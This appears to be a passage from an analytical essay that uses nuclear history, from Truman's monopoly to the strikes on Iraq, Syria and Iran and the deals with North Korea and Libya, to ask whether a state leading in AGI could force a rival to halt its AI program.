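AGI might give its owner a far larger advantage than a few dozen bombs and 30 bombers gave the United States. In 1947, the United States could not reliably find the Soviet program's main sites or destroy them without killing many people. A state with AGI might be able to do both, which would weaken some of the moral objections that restrained Truman. It could also use cyberattacks, whereas Truman had no comparable way to damage the Soviet program without starting a war.

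A government leading in AGI might also be less complacent than Truman's, whose advisers thought the Soviet bomb was years away. Anyone can test Chinese AI models and see that they are only months behind. But the leader would have much less time. Even with a four-year monopoly, the United States built most of its 1949 arsenal that same year.

The largest difference that makes coercion harder today is that the rival has nuclear weapons. In 1946 the Soviet Union could threaten to overrun America's allies in Europe, but it could not destroy American cities, as China now can. The United States would not risk war to stop the Soviet program even when it had a nuclear monopoly. A government facing nuclear retaliation seems unlikely to be bolder, unless it is confident that its AGI could prevent that retaliation.

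Finally, everyone at the Baruch negotiations knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* argues that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis can make radical proposals politically possible. AI may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control it. In that case, the leading state may find it harder to make an offer as radical as Baruch's, and its rival may see less reason to accept one.

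## Later attempts to stop weapons programs by threat or force

Truman's government never ordered Stalin to stop building a bomb. In later decades, governments made that demand of much weaker states, and sometimes bombed their nuclear sites without demanding anything first. Political scientists have counted how often military threats work in general.

### How often threats succeed

Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 compellent threats in Sechser's data, or 41 percent. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) applied a stricter test to the same threats. They counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the state making the threat did not have to use force. They also counted each member of a threatening coalition separately, which gave 242 cases.

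| Challenger | Full compliance (Sechser) | Full compliance without force (Sechser and Fuhrmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | 41% | about 30% |
| State with nuclear weapons | – | 20% |
| State without nuclear weapons | – | 32% |
| State with nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 18% | 16% |
| All other combinations | 46% | 33% |

Ordinary military strength didn't seem to help either. Challengers succeeded 36 percent of the time when they spent more on their armed forces than their targets did, and 60 percent of the time when they spent less.

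Sechser and Fuhrmann then controlled for other influences, such as the stakes and the balance of conventional forces, and estimated a 29 percent probability of success for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one. That difference could easily be due to chance, so they concluded only that nuclear weapons don't help a challenger, not that they hurt. Looser definitions of success gave the same result.

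Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats add little because conventional forces could usually do the same job, using a nuclear weapon would bring a severe international reaction, and the challenger's survival is rarely at stake. Much of this might not apply to AGI. A weapon that could disable a rival's data centers without killing many people would do something existing forces can't, and using it would bring a milder reaction than using a nuclear weapon. The figures on military spending are harder to dismiss, because they cover military strength of every kind.

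These figures may mislead, though, because states choose when to make threats. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes, and in 70 of them the other side gives way before hearing a threat. The strong state threatens the remaining 30, and six comply. Only 20 percent of its threats succeed, but it gets its way in 76 disputes. A weak state with 100 disputes might threaten only the ten opponents it thinks most likely to comply, and succeed with six. Its success rate is 60 percent, although it gets its way in only six disputes.

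Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for such selection effects. By one measure, nuclear powers did not choose harder disputes, since 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. A model that estimated both when states make threats and when the threats work gave much the same results as before. But neither test can measure how determined each target was, which probably decides many of these disputes before anyone makes a threat.

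Sechser has suggested another reason why strong states might fail to coerce weaker ones. Giving in to a powerful challenger is dangerous because the challenger can easily make another demand, so the target has more reason to build a reputation for standing firm. If he is right, a leading state with AGI would meet more resistance for this reason as it grew stronger.

### The dispute over nuclear superiority

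The political scientist Matthew Kroenig rejects these results. Kroenig (2013) argued that if military weakness appears to help a state coerce others, the most likely explanation is a problem with the data. His own study, which used a different database, examined 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states in 20 crises and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to achieve their basic goals. He reasons, much as in the auction in risk, that a state that would lose less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk of one.

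However, Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of the crises in that database contain no coercive threat. The database also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although the threat that preceded it failed and the United States had to fight. The difference between winning by threat and winning by war is essential for a leader who wants to halt a rival's program without fighting.

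In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that having nuclear forces that could survive an attack mattered more than having a larger arsenal. They caution that the sample is small and the results depend on the choice of model. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), from the Stimson Center think tank, is harsher, finding that the historical evidence for superiority is selective and that primary records often contradict it.

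Very few of the threats in either database directly involved nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state threatened to use nuclear weapons unless another state changed its behavior. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis, and a Soviet threat against China in 1969.

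Downes and Glaser argue that superiority should help most when it comes as a surprise. A government that knows about its opponent's weapons takes them into account when deciding whether to stand firm, so only the most stubborn governments are still resisting when a crisis becomes serious. Japan had not taken the atomic bomb into account, and an AGI leader that suddenly revealed a new weapon might gain a similar advantage. But Japan surrendered only after the United States had destroyed two cities, in a war that Japan was already losing.

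The 1969 case is the only one of the three in which a nuclear-armed China was the target. The Soviet Union wanted China to negotiate over their border, and China eventually agreed to talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this victory "feeble", and agreeing to talks is a much smaller concession than giving up a weapons program.

Demands to give up a weapons program are rare in these data. Among the threats by nuclear powers that Sechser and Fuhrmann list, the closest examples are demands that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors. One such threat worked in 1997, but another failed in 1998.

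### Bombing nuclear sites

A state can also attack a program without trying to persuade anyone. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear sites from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less effective because bombers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attackers struck well before the target was close to building a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

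In an earlier paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), the same two political scientists studied when governments attack such sites or seriously consider it. Governments were more likely to do so if they thought the other state might use a bomb or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and it includes abandoned plans as well as actual raids. It may therefore be better at explaining why governments want to attack than why they hold back.

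Individual cases suggest that the expected harm to the attacker does affect decisions to strike. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann reports that the United States decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean sites partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation.

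### Two Israeli air strikes

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in less than two minutes. Israel had not issued an ultimatum. Many people credit the raid with preventing Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years.

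Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The Osiraq reactor was a poor source of plutonium. A bomb needs at least five kilograms, and estimates of the reactor's potential annual output ranged from one kilogram (the CIA) to eight (Israel). French technicians worked there continuously and would probably have noticed an attempt to make enough plutonium for a bomb, which would have required moving heavy radioactive rods about 1,200 times. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off. After the raid, Saddam committed more resources to the program and hid it.

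In *Revisiting Osirak*, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed conclusion. The raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but it also forced the country to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb.

Reiter notes that Saddam had told his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, before Israel's 1981 raid. The raid therefore didn't create his ambition, but it may have turned a vague one into a large, well-hidden project. If so, it replaced a danger Israel could watch with one it couldn't. The 1991 war interrupted the secret program, but Israel could not have counted on that when it attacked.

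Israel's second strike worked better. In September 2007 it bombed al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and is not known to have begun another reactor. George W. Bush had refused to order a US attack on the site. He thought it would be militarily easy, but believed that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback."

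Few leaders condemned Israel. Israel also said nothing in public for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Branwen argued that even a bloodless attack on a great power's AI program would be too humiliating to accept. The Syrian case suggests that silence can reduce the humiliation, though Assad was weak enough to need an excuse for not fighting. A blackout across China's largest data centers would also be much harder to keep quiet.

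### Iraq after 1991

The 1991 Gulf War damaged Iraq's nuclear program far more than the 1981 raid did. But Fuhrmann reports that many American bombs missed, and that some nuclear sites survived because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sanctions were to continue until it did. Over the next few years, inspectors uncovered the secret program and dismantled what was left of it.

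Iraq repeatedly obstructed the weapons inspectors. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant as punishment. In December 1998, after the second demand to readmit inspectors failed, it bombed Iraq with Britain for four days. Only one of the targets seems to have mattered to the nuclear program. The inspectors had left before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

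The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, largely because it believed that Iraq still had banned weapons. American investigators later concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991. He had never proved this, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons. In the model's terms, he had halted but was punished as if he had continued. Any government considering a halt would have to ask whether the leading state would recognize it.

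### North Korea and Libya

In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, found signs that North Korea had lied about its plutonium. North Korea refused further inspections and announced that it would leave the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon. The secretary of defense, William Perry, later said the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it." But North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul, and could have caused enormous losses without nuclear weapons.

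Instead, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium program under IAEA inspection in return for a promise of fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, and the reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and tested its first bomb in October 2006. By then its nuclear program had become much harder to attack, and later sanctions, threats and summits did not end it.

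Critics say the United States paid for a halt that North Korea never intended to keep. Defenders reply that the deal stopped the more advanced half of the program for eight years and that nothing tried since has done as well. Both can be right, and even a temporary halt is very valuable if the leading state has a use for the time. Branwen's complaint about Stuxnet was that the delay it caused had no such use.

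Libya is the clearest case of a state that gave up its nuclear program without a war. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and within weeks American aircraft were flying nuclear equipment out of the country. Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq, and the timing fits. Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, just before the invasion began. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which showed Gaddafi how much they knew.

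Others credit sanctions and diplomacy. Libyan officials had raised giving up banned weapons with the Clinton administration in 1999, four years before the invasion of Iraq. Sanctions had damaged the economy, and Britain and the United States made clear that they wanted a change of policy, not regime. Libya also had little to lose, because many of its centrifuges were still in boxes. Fear of invasion probably affected when Gaddafi settled, but he would have had less reason to settle without the offer of normal relations.

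In March 2011, NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces as they advanced on rebels in Benghazi. That month, a North Korean official said the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The official's reading is unfair to the negotiators, since nobody in 2003 planned for the uprising, and a program whose centrifuges were still in boxes might not have produced a bomb by 2011. But the promise lasted less than eight years and ended under a different American president, which is what the commitment problem predicts. In 2018, North Korea's government reacted furiously when the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as the model for disarming it.

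### Iran

The United States and its allies have tried many ways to stop Iran's nuclear program. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay range from zero to about two years.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment for 10 to 15 years. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the agreement and restored American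 sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The day before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing prevented them. By November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

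Iran was at war with the United States and Israel again in 2026, and in June the American and Iranian governments agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that Iran would dilute its uranium under IAEA supervision, and that the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement. The deal also covered a proposed $300 billion fund for Iran's recovery and the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had listed closing the strait among the ways Iran might retaliate for an attack.

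Vice President J.D. Vance called Iran's promise to invite inspectors back "the first step in permanently ending a nuclear weapons programme" (AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026)). Five months later, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded access in November, when nobody had yet verified the uranium stockpile (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)).

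On December 7, 2026, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorized talks. He said Iranian experts would rebuild the damaged sites (state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). He also said that Iran would enrich uranium whenever it wanted and denied that it was building a bomb (Anadolu Ajansı's *İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu Başkanı*, 2026). Eslami has reason to sound defiant, and Iran may be able to do much less than he suggests. American and Israeli spies may also know more than the IAEA does. But after two wars that badly damaged its program, Iran has not agreed to end it.

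The model from the first section helps to explain how an attack can make a halt less likely. Let *V* be 100, *s* 0.5 and *L* 50. Suppose that *d* is 0.9 with inspectors in the country, and that *p* is 0.8. The target then halts if *A* exceeds 28. An attack makes the threat of another one more believable, so *p* might rise to 0.95. But if the target expels the inspectors and *d* falls to 0.4, it halts only if *A* exceeds 62.

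### What separated success from failure

The results varied widely, even though in every case the state trying to stop the program was much stronger than its target or could bomb it with little resistance.

| Case | Demand | Threat or action | How the target could hit back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | None | Israel bombed a reactor | Hardly at all, while fighting Iran | Reactor destroyed, secret program grew |
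| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Disarm under inspection | War, sanctions, air strikes | Missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 | Program ended in 1991, regime fell in 2003 |
| North Korea, 1994–2006 | Freeze and inspection | Possible air strikes, aid on offer | Artillery aimed at Seoul | Plutonium freeze for eight years, then a bomb |
| Libya, 2003 | Give up the program | Sanctions, implied force, normal relations on offer | Hardly at all | Program ended, regime fell in 2011 |
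| Syria, 2007 | None | Israel bombed a reactor | Missiles at Israel | Reactor destroyed, no known successor |
| Iran, 2015–2018 | Limits and inspection | Sanctions, relief on offer | Attacks on shipping and American bases | Program limited until the United States withdrew |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Give up enrichment | Bombing and war | Missiles, closing the strait | Main plants wrecked, uranium unverified |

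Timing explains part of the difference. Syria had not started its reactor and Libya had barely begun enriching uranium, but Iran had thousands of trained people and knew every step of the process. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer argued that an attack may persuade a state with a small program to give up, but may drive one with advanced technology to build a bomb faster. China's AI program is already advanced, and will be more so by the time the leading state has AGI-designed weapons.

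The successful air strikes also each had a single target, such as the reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, which Israel bombed. Fuhrmann counted six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy in Iran, and China's AI chips are spread across far more data centers. China's nearest equivalent to a single target is its supply of foreign chips and chipmaking machines. Cutting off that supply would be more like intercepting Libya's centrifuge parts than bombing al-Kibar, and it would not require weapons designed by AGI. But unlike Libya, which could not make its own centrifuges, China already makes its own AI chips.

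Inspections gave the most reliable results, in Iraq during the 1990s and in Iran after 2015. Iraq accepted them because it had lost a war, and Iran accepted them in exchange for sanctions relief. China is not a defeated country, so its government would want something in return. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because a trained model is much easier to hide than uranium, which can be weighed and takes large plants to enrich.

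All three negotiated halts came with benefits. North Korea was promised fuel and reactors, Libya normal relations, and Iran relief from sanctions. A country leading in AI could offer China things worth much more than fuel oil, such as new medicines or access to its best models. But China's economy is huge, so it needs outside help much less than those three countries did. Chinese leaders would also remember that the United States left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with its main limits.

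A government also has to expect that it will survive giving up its weapons program. Saddam Hussein ended his nuclear program and Muammar Gaddafi gave his up, and both later lost power to forces backed by American air power. North Korea kept its program, and Kim Jong Un remains in power. Three cases don't prove much, and each government had other reasons for its choices, but leaders elsewhere have concluded that giving up a weapons program is dangerous.

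No state in the table was a great power with nuclear weapons when another state tried to stop its program. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's program, but neither did. In the early 1960s Kennedy looked at ways to destroy China's nuclear sites, including Taiwanese saboteurs and even tactical nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, and it had a few bombs by 1969, when the Soviet Union seriously considered a strike. China was much poorer and weaker in the 1960s than it is now.

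Libya gave up the weapons program that might one day have protected its regime, whereas China could stop building AGI and keep its nuclear weapons. As long as those weapons still deterred the country leading in AGI, China's government would be safer after stopping than Gaddafi was, but it could also more easily refuse to stop.
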